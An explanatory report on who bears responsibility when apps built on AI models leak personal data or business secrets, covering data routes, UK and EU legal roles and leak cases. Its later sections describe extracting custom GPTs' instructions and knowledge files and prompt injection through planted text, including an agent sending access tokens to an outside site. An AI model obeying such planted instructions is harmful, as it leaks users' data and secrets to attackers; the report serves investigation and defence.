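# Who is responsible when an app built on an AI model leaks personal data or secrets

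## The companies behind a custom AI app and what each can be responsible for

A custom AI app is software that puts someone else's AI model to a particular use, such as answering customers' questions or drafting letters. At least two companies are usually involved. The model provider trains a foundation model, a general-purpose model that many products run on, and sells access to it, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). The app builder, which may be a company or one person, builds the app on that model. Users may find or run the app through a host platform, which is either a chat service with its own app directory, such as ChatGPT, or a mobile app store. When the app leaks what people typed into it, regulators, courts and the companies have to work out who owes what to whom, which depends first on where the message went and who kept a copy.

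### One message, stop by stop

Suppose staff at a letting agency use a drafting app made by a small software firm. An employee asks the app for a letter to a tenant who is three months behind on rent and has never heard of the app. The employee pastes in the tenant's name, the arrears and the discounted fee the agency has agreed with the landlord.

The employee types into a web page or phone app the builder wrote, and the text goes to the builder's server. There the builder's code adds standing instructions and perhaps passages from a knowledge file, a document the builder has uploaded for the model to use in its answers. Many builders also save the conversation in a database so that users can come back to it. The builder can read the saved conversations, decides how long to keep them and controls their deletion. OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* excludes content that OpenAI processes for API customers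 such as the builder. OpenAI's agreement with the builder governs that content instead.

Some builders use a router, a service that forwards prompts to whichever company runs the chosen model. One router, OpenRouter, does not normally store prompts or responses unless its customer opts in. The customer is the builder, not the letting agency, and a builder who lets OpenRouter use the text to improve its product gets 1% off the price of every model. OpenRouter may keep material that it flags as possible child sexual abuse imagery, and for some models either OpenRouter or the company running the model may keep any prompt to prevent abuse. OpenRouter always stores metadata, such as the length of each prompt, and offers no way to delete activity logs. It also lets the companies that run the models follow their own retention policies.

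OpenAI, the model provider, by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where it needs them to protect its services or other people. What else it keeps depends on which part of the API the builder chose. The basic chat service stores no conversation beyond those logs, apart from short-lived caches and audio. The newer Responses service keeps each response for at least 30 days by default, and uploaded files stay until the builder deletes them or they reach an expiry date set by the builder. Two apps that look identical to the letting agency can therefore leave different data at OpenAI. Builders can apply for zero data retention, which keeps prompts out of the abuse logs, though OpenAI still keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child abuse material.

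By contrast, Anthropic does not keep conversation content by default, according to its *API and data retention*, unless a feature needs it or the model is a Covered Model, meaning one Anthropic considers capable enough to need extra safeguards. Covered Models require 30 days' retention. Anthropic may also keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even if the customer has a zero-retention agreement. In an apparently older support article, *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic promises only to delete content within 30 days, with exceptions. The 30-day rule for Covered Models applies on every platform that offers them, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. So a builder who upgrades from an older Claude model to Claude Fable 5.2 may start a 30-day store of messages that nobody kept before, and users would notice no change except better letters.

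The company that trained the model is not always the one that runs it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, offers models from several providers through a service called Bedrock. When Claude Fable 5 arrived there in June 2026, customers had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Under the current terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps the text for up to 30 days, may have its own staff review it and no longer passes it to Anthropic. Anyone investigating a leak from such an app would need to know when the app was used, as well as which model it used, to work out which company held the text.

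A builder can also choose to share its API logs with Google, and human reviewers may then read them. Google's *Data logging and sharing* requires the builder to confirm that it has the necessary permissions, and asks builders not to contribute logs that contain sensitive or confidential information. The tenant's arrears are sensitive information, but the tenant has no part in the builder's decision to share the logs.

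To write the letter, the model may need the rent ledger, which is in the agency's accounting software. The model can send data to or fetch data from an outside service like this through a link called an action or connector. The service then keeps whatever it receives under its own retention rules, as OpenAI warns builders who attach such services to its API. A connector also brings in outside text, which creates a risk of prompt injection, where text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the app builder's or the user's.

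The finished letter travels back through the same companies, and a log that holds the question often holds the answer too. If the employee presses "delete" in the app, the builder can clear its own database. But the provider's abuse log expires on its own schedule, the router's activity log remains, and the accounting service keeps what it received until someone separately asks it to delete the data.

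### Four arrangements

That is the route of a wrapper app, which has its own interface and storage and sends users' messages to one or more outside models. The builder picks the model, the router and the retention settings, and can read every message that crosses its server. It keeps this control and access even under a zero-retention agreement with the model provider. Anthropic rejects calls made straight from a browser by customers who have such an agreement, and tells them to send requests from their own server, where the builder can log anything.

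A hosted assistant runs inside the host platform. The best-known kind is the GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a builder sets up with instructions and knowledge files, without needing to write code. OpenAI is then both the model provider and the host platform. Builders cannot view individual conversations, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, so a builder can hardly leak the chat history, but it can still leak what it uploaded. If the builder adds an action that calls its own server, parts of what users type may also reach that server, which OpenAI neither audits nor controls.

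*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2025) covers 119,274 GPTs and their 4,592 embedded actions, collected in May 2024. The researchers classified the data each action asked for and compared it with the action's privacy policy. Only 5.8% of the actions clearly disclosed what they collected, and some collected passwords, which OpenAI prohibited. These figures describe what the actions were set up to ask for, because the researchers relied on the actions' written specifications and did not run them. They also point out that OpenAI's deletion controls may not reach data that an action has already sent elsewhere.

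OpenAI is retiring GPTs, with a standard date of 11 December 2026 for Enterprise workspaces. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* extends the transition to all ChatGPT plans but doesn't give the same dates for each. GPTs are being replaced by plugins, which can be set up in several ways, so a user can't tell who receives a message just from knowing that they are using a plugin. Some plugins contain only written instructions and reference material, which puts the builder in about the same position as the maker of a simple GPT. Others include an app that connects to an outside service. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* also describes a setup in which OpenAI hosts the builder's app as well.

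When an app inside a chat service calls the builder's server, the chat service keeps the conversation and the builder receives part of it. In ChatGPT, that part can include relevant conversation content, relevant "memories" that ChatGPT has saved from earlier chats, and the user's IP address and approximate location, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. The builder handles this data under its own privacy policy. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require builders to publish such a policy and request only the data that the task needs, and forbid them to pull or reconstruct the full chat log. However, OpenAI does not run the server that receives the data. If the user disconnects the app, the existing chats stay in ChatGPT. In some Enterprise workspaces, the user's employer can also obtain records of conversations and of the requests sent to apps.

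In the last arrangement, the builder runs an open-weight model on its own machines. Anyone can download such a model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced. No outside model company receives the prompts, so the model's developer never sees the tenant's name. The builder alone controls how prompts are read, stored and deleted, unless it adds connectors or rents the machines. The developer may still bear some responsibility, because the weights can contain personal data from the training material and can't be recalled once they are public.

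| Arrangement | Who keeps the chat history | What the app builder can read | Who runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper app | App builder, with temporary copies at the model provider in many cases | Everything that crosses its server | Model provider or a cloud company |
| Hosted assistant | Host platform | No conversations, except parts that an action sends to the builder's own server | Host platform |
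| App inside a chat service | Host platform, with a partial copy at the builder | What the chat service sends with each request | Host platform |
| App on an open-weight model | App builder | Everything | App builder |

### Personal data and business secrets

The employee's message contained two kinds of sensitive information, which the law treats very differently. The name and the arrears are personal data, which in EU and UK law means any information about an identified or identifiable living person. Leaving out the name would not help much if the letter still mentioned the flat. The discounted fee is a business secret. If the landlord is a company, data protection law does not cover the fee because it is not information about a person. The agency would have to rely on a confidentiality clause or on trade secrets law, which in the EU and the UK protects information that has commercial value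 because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Pasting the fee into an app whose suppliers may read it makes it harder to show that the agency took such steps. The same applies to a builder's own secrets, such as a confidential price list in a knowledge file. A client list with named contacts falls under both data protection and trade secrets law.

For personal data, most duties depend on which of three roles a company has. A controller decides why and how personal data are processed. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions. Joint controllers make these decisions together for the same data, though they need not share responsibility equally. In the example, the letting agency is probably the controller, because it chose to use tenants' data to chase rent, and the software firm is its processor. If the firm had offered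 the app to consumers for its own purposes, it would probably be a controller itself.

Model providers tend to present themselves as processors for API traffic, but which company claims the role can depend on the product. Anthropic is the processor on Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS is the processor on Amazon Bedrock. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, looks at who has real influence over the processing, not just at the labels in the terms. Its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation that set out its emerging thinking, suggested that a model's developer and the organisation that uses the model will often be joint controllers. The ICO also assigns roles separately for each activity, so one company can be a processor when it answers a prompt and a controller when it decides to train on that prompt.

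The ICO and the EU AI Act use "deployer" differently. The ICO calls the model provider the "developer" and uses "deployer" loosely for an organisation that puts the model to use, which can include an app builder. In the EU AI Act, a deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority in a non-personal activity, which here is the letting agency.

### Three senses of responsibility

A company can be responsible for a leak in three ways. It may have a duty to a regulator, such as the duty to secure personal data or to report a personal data breach, which is a security failure that leads to personal data being lost, altered, disclosed or accessed. It may owe compensation to the person harmed. It may also face a claim from another company once somebody has paid.

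Contracts mostly affect claims between the companies. They may include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses, or a liability cap, which limits what one party can recover from the other. Neither binds an injured person who didn't sign the contract. That person may also be able to rely on joint and several liability, a rule that lets them claim the whole loss from any one of the liable companies and leaves the companies to divide it among themselves.

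Suppose the software firm had hired a contractor to set up its database, and the contractor left it open to the internet. Strangers download the arrears records of several hundred tenants. As controller, the agency has to report the breach to the ICO. The tenants could sue the agency, but they sue the software firm, which as a processor had its own duty to keep the data secure, and a court awards them £40,000. The contractor had promised to indemnify the firm, but their contract caps that liability at £10,000, so the firm bears the other £30,000. The model provider did nothing wrong and owes nothing, even though the letter could not have been produced without its model.

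The landlord's discounted fee was in the same database. If other landlords see it and demand the same terms, the agency's loss may well exceed the tenants'. Data protection rules won't help the agency recover that loss. It can rely only on trade secrets law and whatever the software firm promised about confidentiality.

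## Tracing a leak to the app's own database, code or trackers

It makes sense to look for a leak first in the app builder's own systems. The builder of a wrapper app stores the chat history, writes the code that controls who can open it, and chooses which outside scripts run on the page. A fault in any of these can expose conversations even when the model works correctly.

### Chat & Ask AI's open database

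Chat & Ask AI is a wrapper app that lets users pick a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Codeway, the Turkish company that makes it, claims it has more than 50 million users. In January 2026 an independent researcher who goes by Harry found that he could read the app's database. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, he had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, and extracted about a million messages from 60,000 users to analyse. The totals are Harry's own, and his sample is better evidence of the database's contents than of its size.

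The database ran on Firebase, a Google service that phone apps can use instead of a server of their own. In an older design, the builder's server sits between the app and the database and controls what each user can see. With Firebase, the app can connect to the database directly, and anyone who takes the app apart can find the database's address inside. The builder writes access rules to keep strangers out, and Google's servers enforce them. A sound rule for a chat app lets a signed-in user read only the conversations stored under that user's own ID.

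Reports differ on what Codeway's rules allowed. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) describes a well-known mistake in which the builder leaves the rules set to public, so anyone with the address can read, change or delete the data. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* gives the same explanation. But 404 Media reports that Firebase by default makes it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user, and that such users could reach the app's storage. By that account, the rules required visitors to sign in but didn't restrict them to their own conversations. None of the three reports quotes the rules.

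Each user's file held a complete chat history with timestamps, the name the user had given the chatbot, the settings and the chosen model. The database also exposed data from users of Codeway's other apps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have kept their own logs of the prompts, but Codeway made and kept the copies that Harry read. CyberGuy (2026) also says that the model companies ran the models and the app handled the storage. The database included conversations with all three companies' models, which supports this account, because Anthropic would have no reason to hold a user's chats with Gemini.

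Harry told Codeway about the fault on 20 January, and Codeway reportedly fixed it in all its apps within hours. It didn't need help from any model provider. Nobody has established how long the database had been open or whether anyone else copied it.

### How many other apps had the same fault

Harry also built a tool that scans apps for this kind of Firebase fault. Malwarebytes and Hackread report that 103 of the 200 iOS apps he scanned had the fault. According to earlier reports, Firehound, a public registry of leaking apps run by the security group CovertLabs, listed 198 iOS apps in January, and data was accessible in 196 of them.

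The two figures measure different things. Firehound exists to list apps that leak, so it is unsurprising that nearly all of its entries do. heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps* calls its selection criteria unclear and points out that the registry also includes fitness, education and entertainment apps. Harry removes apps once their developers have fixed the fault, so the number of entries also depends on the date. The 103 out of 200 looks more like a failure rate, but it doesn't show that half of all AI apps leak, because the reports don't describe how Harry chose the 200 apps. The scan shows that one person with an automated tool could find more than a hundred open app databases.

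The counts for Chat & Ask AI itself also changed. In January, *iOS Apps Have Been Leaking Users' Information* (Volvoikar, 2026) reported 406 million records from over 18 million users, including 380 million messages. The total is higher than the number of messages because it also covers names and email addresses, but that doesn't explain why later reports gave fewer messages (300 million) from more users (25 million). Codeway's records could settle this, and a regulator would want them anyway because the number of people affected matters when a company reports a breach.

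Some independent evidence suggests that the fault is common enough to look for first. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) tested a group of health chatbot apps and found three with Firebase databases that anyone with the link could open. One of the three exposed prompts, responses and API keys, which are the passwords programs use with each other. The researchers couldn't tell whether the conversations came from patients or test accounts.

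### Storage that belongs to a supplier

Chat apps also keep files in cloud storage "buckets", which have their own access settings. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported finding an open bucket belonging to the router 302.ai. The bucket held 17.6 million files totalling 22.72 terabytes, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Images, video and audio took up most of the space. The bucket also held more than 144,000 chat logs, some with dates of birth and home addresses that users had probably typed in themselves, and documents that people appeared to have uploaded for private analysis. 302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews contacted it. Cybernews thought the leak was probably an accident but couldn't be sure of the cause, and found no sign that criminals had taken the files.

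Some of the logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a well-known sex doll manufacturer. Its customers thought they were writing to the manufacturer, and most had presumably never heard of 302.ai. If the manufacturer had checked only its own database, it would have found nothing wrong. An investigator therefore needs a list of every place the app stores data, including storage the builder rents, and the company that controls access to each.

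Microsoft's Azure cloud service hosted the bucket, but it belonged to 302.ai, and nothing in the findings suggests a breach at the companies whose models 302.ai offered. The same ownership test can instead trace a leak to the model provider. In November 2026 the exposed cloud systems belonged to MiniMax, a Chinese model provider, and The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) reports that they exposed data even from users who had opted out of storage. An app built on MiniMax could therefore have had a leak even if its builder had fully secured the app's own database.

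### Faults in the builder's code

A database that is closed to the public can still leak if the builder's code lets the wrong people in. Bondu, which makes an AI toy, had a web portal for reading children's conversations with the toy. Anyone with a Gmail account could log in and read them, according to the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). The portal evidently checked that visitors had a Google account but not that they were authorized to read the logs. The case resembles 404 Media's account of Chat & Ask AI, though here the fault was in a portal.

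Some builders write a password into the app's code, where anyone who can read the code can use it, but this looks like a smaller problem than open databases. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) identified 65 such apps on Replicate and Hugging Face, two sites where developers publish AI apps. That is a tiny share of the apps it covered, which numbered roughly 940,000 on Hugging Face alone, judging by the study's other figures.

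### How trackers pick up conversations

Most commercial websites run scripts from other companies that count visitors, measure advertising or record what people click. A script like this can usually read the page's address, title and text, and send them to the company that made it. On a shoe shop's site, the title might be "Men's Running Shoes". A chatbot site usually gives each conversation its own page, with a title that the service generates from the user's message. If the letting agency's employee asks for a letter about a tenant's arrears, the title may well contain the tenant's name and the word "arrears", and the script sends it to the company that made the script, just as it would send a product name.

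In May 2026, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues tested whether 42 chatbot sites sent users' conversations to tracking companies (*Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). Twenty-five were general-purpose sites and 17 offered education, health or legal help. On each site, they opened a new account, accepted the cookies, submitted set prompts and moved between conversations, recording everything the browser sent out. The prompts included a message about anxiety symptoms for health sites and a question about immigration status for legal sites. The researchers then searched the traffic to trackers for the prompts and conversation titles. Twenty-one sites sent titles to trackers, and nine sent prompts word for word.

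The researchers then examined nine of the leaking general-purpose sites with a modified browser that logs what each script reads. All nine leaked a conversation's title when the user returned to it, but only six leaked anything when the user submitted a prompt. A tester who sent one message and stopped would have missed the leaks on the other three. On Writesonic, even deleting a conversation sent its title to Google Analytics.

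Most of the scripts read the page title, as they would on any site. Microsoft Clarity, which lets site owners replay a visit, copied the prompt from the text box on Writesonic and ZenoChat before the site had generated a title. You.com put the prompt in the page's address, so any script that recorded the address received the whole prompt.

Tracking companies could often link a conversation to the person who had it. Of the 13 general-purpose sites that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracking company, sometimes in a scrambled form that the company can match against addresses it already holds. On eight of them, one company received both the email address and the conversation. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the two together in the same request to Meta and to ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

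Bekos and colleagues ran only one session per setup, from the eastern United States, and left out phone apps and paid accounts. They always accepted cookies, so their figures don't show what happens when a European user refuses them. Their method may also have missed some text. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), a slightly earlier study of 20 chatbots, found that ChatOn, Genspark and SeaArt sent readable parts of both the prompt and the chatbot's reply to Clarity. On those three sites, Bekos and colleagues found titles at most. The sites may have changed between the two studies, but Jazlan and colleagues also decompressed the traffic before searching it, a step that Bekos and colleagues don't describe.

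### What happens when users refuse cookies

In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, covered some of the conditions that the Stony Brook team left out. They studied ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Mistral's Le Chat and Meta AI. According to MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026), the researchers ran scripted conversations in May 2026 as guests and with free and paid accounts, first accepting cookies and then refusing them. They also tested the Android apps, except Gemini's, whose traffic they couldn't extract.

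Six of the nine AI chatbot websites and three of the eight Android apps sent conversation links, titles, prompts or screenshots to other companies. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports that 80.8% of the third-party services stayed active even when users refused cookies, although an active service does not necessarily receive anything from the conversation.

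The "six of nine" count includes sites that sent only a conversation's address, which exposes the text only if anyone with the address can open it. The team's disclosure page from May, LeakyLM, covers four of the services, which differed in who could open a conversation. Guest chats on Grok were always public, so a tracker that received the address could have opened the chat. On Claude, a customer-support tool called Intercom received the address about every two minutes while a user was logged in, regardless of their cookie choices, but only the user could open the conversation unless they had shared it.

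In *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner argues that the disclosure is more dramatic than its evidence warrants, because a leaked address could open a conversation only on Grok and in some Perplexity configurations. The researchers say they have no evidence that trackers read any chats. The criticism is fair about addresses, but a conversation's title alone can be revealing, and ChatGPT sent titles to Google Analytics for logged-in free users even if they refused cookies. On Grok, if users had accepted cookies, TikTok's script also received screenshots and message text from conversations they had shared.

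### When the model provider is also the builder

Most of these nine services belong to companies that train their own models, but when it comes to trackers, they are in the same position as any app builder. OpenAI was responsible for having Google Analytics on ChatGPT's pages because it ran the site, and it would have been just as responsible if the site had used another company's model. The letting agency's prompts go through the API, not ChatGPT's web pages, so if the tenant's name turns up at an advertising company, the software firm can't blame the trackers on ChatGPT's pages and has to check its own.

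Site owners can also fix this kind of leak themselves. By the time Bekos and colleagues finished their study, ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers that collected conversations. TheLawGPT stopped its leak by changing a tracker's settings. The owners may not have known what the scripts were collecting. Several said in their privacy notices that they didn't share data for targeted advertising, although advertising scripts on their pages did.

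### Records that show where a leak began

When a leak involves a database or bucket, the investigator should first save a dated copy of the access rules as they stood before anyone fixed them, because a quick repair protects users but can destroy the evidence. The investigator can then test those rules by creating two accounts and trying to open one account's conversation from the other. If Codeway didn't keep its old rules, it may now be impossible to tell whether its database was fully public or open to anyone who signed in.

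Access logs can show who read the data and when, if the builder had switched them on. If it hadn't, the lack of a record doesn't mean that nobody read the data. Cybernews found no evidence of theft from 302.ai's bucket, but it was looking from the outside. 302.ai's own logs, if they exist, would be much better evidence.

Leaked material often shows where it came from. The logs from 302.ai recorded the model used and the cost of each exchange, as expected from a company that resells access to many models. A model provider's logs would normally contain only traffic to its own models. Investigators should also check the leaked files for keys. If a builder's open database contains the builder's key to the model provider, a thief may be able to use that key to fetch whatever the builder has stored with the provider. The provider's logs would then show the theft, although the leak began with the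 builder.

The best evidence of a leak to trackers is a recording of the traffic from a test conversation that contains a made-up name. The tester should also reopen old chats, delete one, and repeat the test with cookies refused, then decompress the traffic before searching it for the name. A list of the outside companies that a site allows to run scripts doesn't show which of them receive data. ChatGPT's list included Facebook and TikTok, but the IMDEA researchers saw neither receive anything.

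However, browser recordings don't show data that a site passes on from its own servers. LeakyLM found settings on Claude's site for forwarding user events, including email addresses and conversation URLs, from Anthropic's servers to eleven advertising and analytics services if the user accepted cookies. To trace such transfers, an investigator would need the server's settings and logs, which only the site's owner can provide.

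### Whether Google or Apple could have prevented the leak

Safer defaults would help with some of these faults. If 404 Media is right about Chat & Ask AI, Google could have made it harder for a stranger to become an "authenticated" user, or warned Codeway that its rules let every user read everyone else's chats. If the rules instead allowed public access, Google could have detected that automatically, since Harry did so from outside with a homemade tool. But Codeway still had to write rules that suited its app, and Google could not know which records were meant to be private.

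A builder can also undo a safe default. WotNot, a chatbot company that exposed 346,000 customer files in 2024, admitted that it had changed its storage bucket's access settings for a particular purpose and then failed to check the result properly. Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files* adds that WotNot already offered private storage to its enterprise customers, while the exposed files seem to have come from customers on its free plan.

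Apple says it vets App Store apps for security, a claim that TechRadar's *Welcome to the 'AI slop' security crisis* contrasts with the 198 apps in Firehound. Whatever the law requires of app stores, Apple could have run a scan like Harry's on every new chat app. It would have had to keep scanning after launch, because a builder can change an app's database rules at any time without sending Apple a new version.

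Neither measure would affect trackers on a website. Bekos and colleagues suggest that tracking companies could make versions of their tools that ignore the content of chats, and that chatbot sites could use less specific page titles. A builder can change the titles in an afternoon. If every conversation page is titled "Chat", most of these scripts will have nothing to pass on, though Clarity could still read the words on the page.

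## Tracing a leak to the model, the host platform or an intermediary

An app can still leak data after its builder locks the database and removes every tracker. The model may repeat text that the builder wanted to keep from users, or a company that the prompts pass through may copy them. Builders can reduce both risks, but some faults are in other companies' systems, and only those companies can fix them.

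### Why a model can reveal its instructions

The builder's standing instructions and the letting agency employee's request reach the model as one long text. The model writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Wei and Xue (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, write this as r = f(p ⊕ q), where p is the builder's instructions, q is the user's message, ⊕ joins the two, and f is the model, which produces the response r.

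Unlike a database, a model has no access rules that control who can read the builder's instructions. It has only a trained tendency to put those instructions first and to refuse requests to reveal them. It doesn't reliably separate instructions it should follow from text it should only read, so a request it has refused may succeed when reworded.

Knowledge files carry the same risk, because the model can repeat anything it can use in an answer. To answer a question about prices, for example, it needs either passages from the price list in its input or a tool that can open the file.

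In the month OpenAI launched GPTs, Yu, Wu and colleagues at Northwestern University released *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023). They reported 97% success in extracting instructions from custom GPTs and 100% in extracting files. Wei and Xue later tested 10,000 GPTs and extracted the instructions from 98.8% of them with one or more prepared requests. For half of the rest, they reconstructed the instructions over a longer conversation, although the reconstructions may not match the originals word for word.

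Some builders had told their GPTs to keep the instructions secret, but 77.5% of the GPTs with this kind of defence still revealed them after basic attempts to extract them. Longer defences worked better, especially when they included examples of suspicious questions and set replies to them.

A builder should therefore assume that a determined user can read the instructions. This often matters little because many instructions only tell the model to be polite and stay on topic. But if the software firm had put the agency's discounted fee in the instructions, the firm would struggle to argue that the leak was unforeseeable.

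### Knowledge files on the host platform

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When GPT Spills the Tea*, looked for ways knowledge files could leak other than through the model's answers. They worked as outsiders with an ordinary ChatGPT account. They used the public descriptions of 651,022 GPTs, collected in July 2024, and then held a conversation with each of 1,466 GPTs while recording the messages between OpenAI's servers and the user's browser.

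About 24% of the GPTs had knowledge files. The public descriptions exposed the number and type of these files, which the page didn't need. At the start of each conversation, the server also sent the browser the files' titles and sizes. In many GPTs, a search tool then sent the contents as well, which exposed 55.3% of the files in the GPTs tested. The tool took the smallest files first and stopped at roughly 100,000 tokens, so smaller files were more likely to be exposed. Any user who knew how to inspect the browser's traffic could get all of this without tricking the model.

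The worst fault involved Code Interpreter, a tool that lets the model run programs on files. OpenAI meant to let only the builder download the original files, but a gap in its access check let other users download them too. The researchers tested 450 GPTs that had knowledge files. They downloaded files from 284 of the 296 with Code Interpreter switched on (95.95%) and from none of the 154 with it off. Of the other 12 with it on, six had a technical error that blocked every download, and six had instructions from the builder that forbade disclosure, though the latter six were still open to leaks through the search tool.

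Such a leak may also harm outsiders whose work the builder uploaded. Shen and colleagues reviewed 566 of the downloaded PDFs and classed 163 as copyright infringements, including books from major publishers. They also found internal documents from a listed company and exam training materials priced at more than $2,000.

Asking the model directly for its files worked less well. The researchers compared the file titles in the models' answers with those in the traffic and found 84% accuracy with Code Interpreter on and 65% with it off. Some models listed only some of their files, and others made files up. Made-up files weaken the 100% figure from 2023. Shen and colleagues point out that earlier tests generally counted any file name or content in an answer as a success without checking that it was real. Another test, on 1,000 GPTs, succeeded 41.2% of the time. The 95.95% figure is firmer evidence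 because the researchers had the actual files.

Builders had few good defences. They could switch off Code Interpreter, but their users would lose its features. They could also add an instruction against disclosure. In a small test, one such instruction worked on its own but failed every time the GPT had any other instructions. Another, which explicitly forbade downloads, worked in nearly every case. For the search tool, the researchers suggested uploading about 100,000 tokens of random text first, so that the tool would fetch that and never reach the real files. That works around the fault, but only OpenAI can repair it.

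A careful builder who tested the GPT from a second account would have seen an ordinary download fail and might reasonably have concluded that the file was safe, so OpenAI is mainly responsible for the Code Interpreter leak. But the builder still chose what to upload. If the file contained tenants' names and the GPT was public, the model could have repeated them to a stranger even if OpenAI's access check had been perfect.

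OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' report, but the paper doesn't record a fix. Its figures are for GPTs in 2024. In the plugins that are replacing GPTs, the model can still repeat any reference material it reads, but the download rate may differ.

### Text planted by an outsider

Someone who doesn't use the app can still extract data from it. Suppose the drafting app can read the letting agency's incoming email, and a stranger sends a message containing instructions for the model. If the model follows them, it may look up other tenants' arrears and send that information out through a connector, without anyone having broken into a system. The employee sees an ordinary request for a letter.

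Coding agents have the same weakness, and they often have access to passwords and keys. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* demonstrates this with an agent called Devin, which sent access tokens to an outside website after reading text planted in a bug report.

This kind of leak requires private data, text from a stranger and a way to send data out. The builder can usually remove one of them. For example, the drafting app could read email without access to the whole rent ledger, or ask the employee to approve anything it sends. The host platform can enforce such approvals and limit which outside addresses the model can reach. The model provider can train the model to resist planted instructions, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't guarantee that they will fail.

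An investigator tracing the leak needs the log of what the model sent through its connectors and a copy of everything it read just before. A transfer that the user never asked for suggests prompt injection, and the planted text may show where the data was meant to go. If that text was on a web page, the attacker can remove it, so the app should keep the version the model read.

### Prompts copied by hosting companies and resellers

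Open-weight models are often hosted by companies that had no part in training them. A router may choose among several hosts for each request, and the app's builder may not know which one received a particular prompt.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports the results of a test by Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, of what happens to prompts on these routes. From July to November 2026, its team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services, each with unique web links and credentials. The credentials included working keys to empty AWS accounts. If anyone opened a link or tried a key, Dragos could trace it to the prompt that contained it. Security teams call this kind of bait a canary token.

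Attackers broke into three hosts, starting in mid-July, and none of the hosts knew until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the largest breach, the attackers took every prompt Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, along with a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours, searched for more credentials and attempted to create their own user accounts.

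The host had rejected some of the stolen prompts before any model ran, so the attackers were probably copying traffic as it entered the host's systems. If so, the model's behaviour had nothing to do with the theft. One attacker seems to have had access to two hosts' systems at once, because secrets from both turned up on a single rented server.

The hosts processed Dragos's prompts alongside those of real customers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied the customers' prompts too. Dragos couldn't observe this directly, but attackers who copy all incoming traffic have no reason to exclude other customers' prompts.

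Other prompts leaked without a break-in. One marketplace sends each request to the cheapest seller, and some sellers turned on logging and read the prompts they received. These sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, some of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces runs on stolen keys. A builder who bought that capacity would be sending users' messages to someone already breaking the law.

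Many of the leaked prompts carried a "zero data retention" flag. The flag doesn't protect against an intruder who copies prompts as they arrive, and some of the companies that received flagged prompts seem to have ignored it. The system of a Chinese AI lab that Dragos doesn't name opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those flagged for zero retention or no data collection. One large US provider was still visiting a link more than two months after receiving the only request that contained it.

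### What a planted secret can and can't prove

In the largest breach, Dragos had sent each AWS key to only one host, in a single request, so when someone used a key, Dragos knew which request had leaked and when it had been sent. Few other methods give a builder such precise evidence about a company whose logs it can't see.

But a canary identifies a route, which may include companies the sender has never heard of. The seller in France tested a key that Dragos had sent through a router outside the marketplace. That router had been quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace, and its operator has since told Dragos that this has stopped. A customer would naturally have suspected the router's usual hosts. Prompts sent to US hosts that offer the Chinese lab's models also drew visits from the lab's own system. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it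 couldn't identify.

A builder who suspects a particular host can send one canary directly to it and another through the router. If someone later uses only the second canary, the router or a company behind it is the likelier source, though one pair of tests wouldn't be conclusive.

The use of a secret also doesn't show why a person or program read it. On 24 November the Chinese model provider MiniMax said that its security monitoring had logged links from some forwarded requests and opened some of them automatically. A security scanner is a much less alarming explanation than a thief, but the Chinese-language article *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) reports that some of these requests were marked for zero data retention, so MiniMax stored part of what customers had asked it not to store. MiniMax has switched the system off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored links. Apart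 from the visits to the links, it found no disclosure of prompts or responses to outsiders in the requests it checked.

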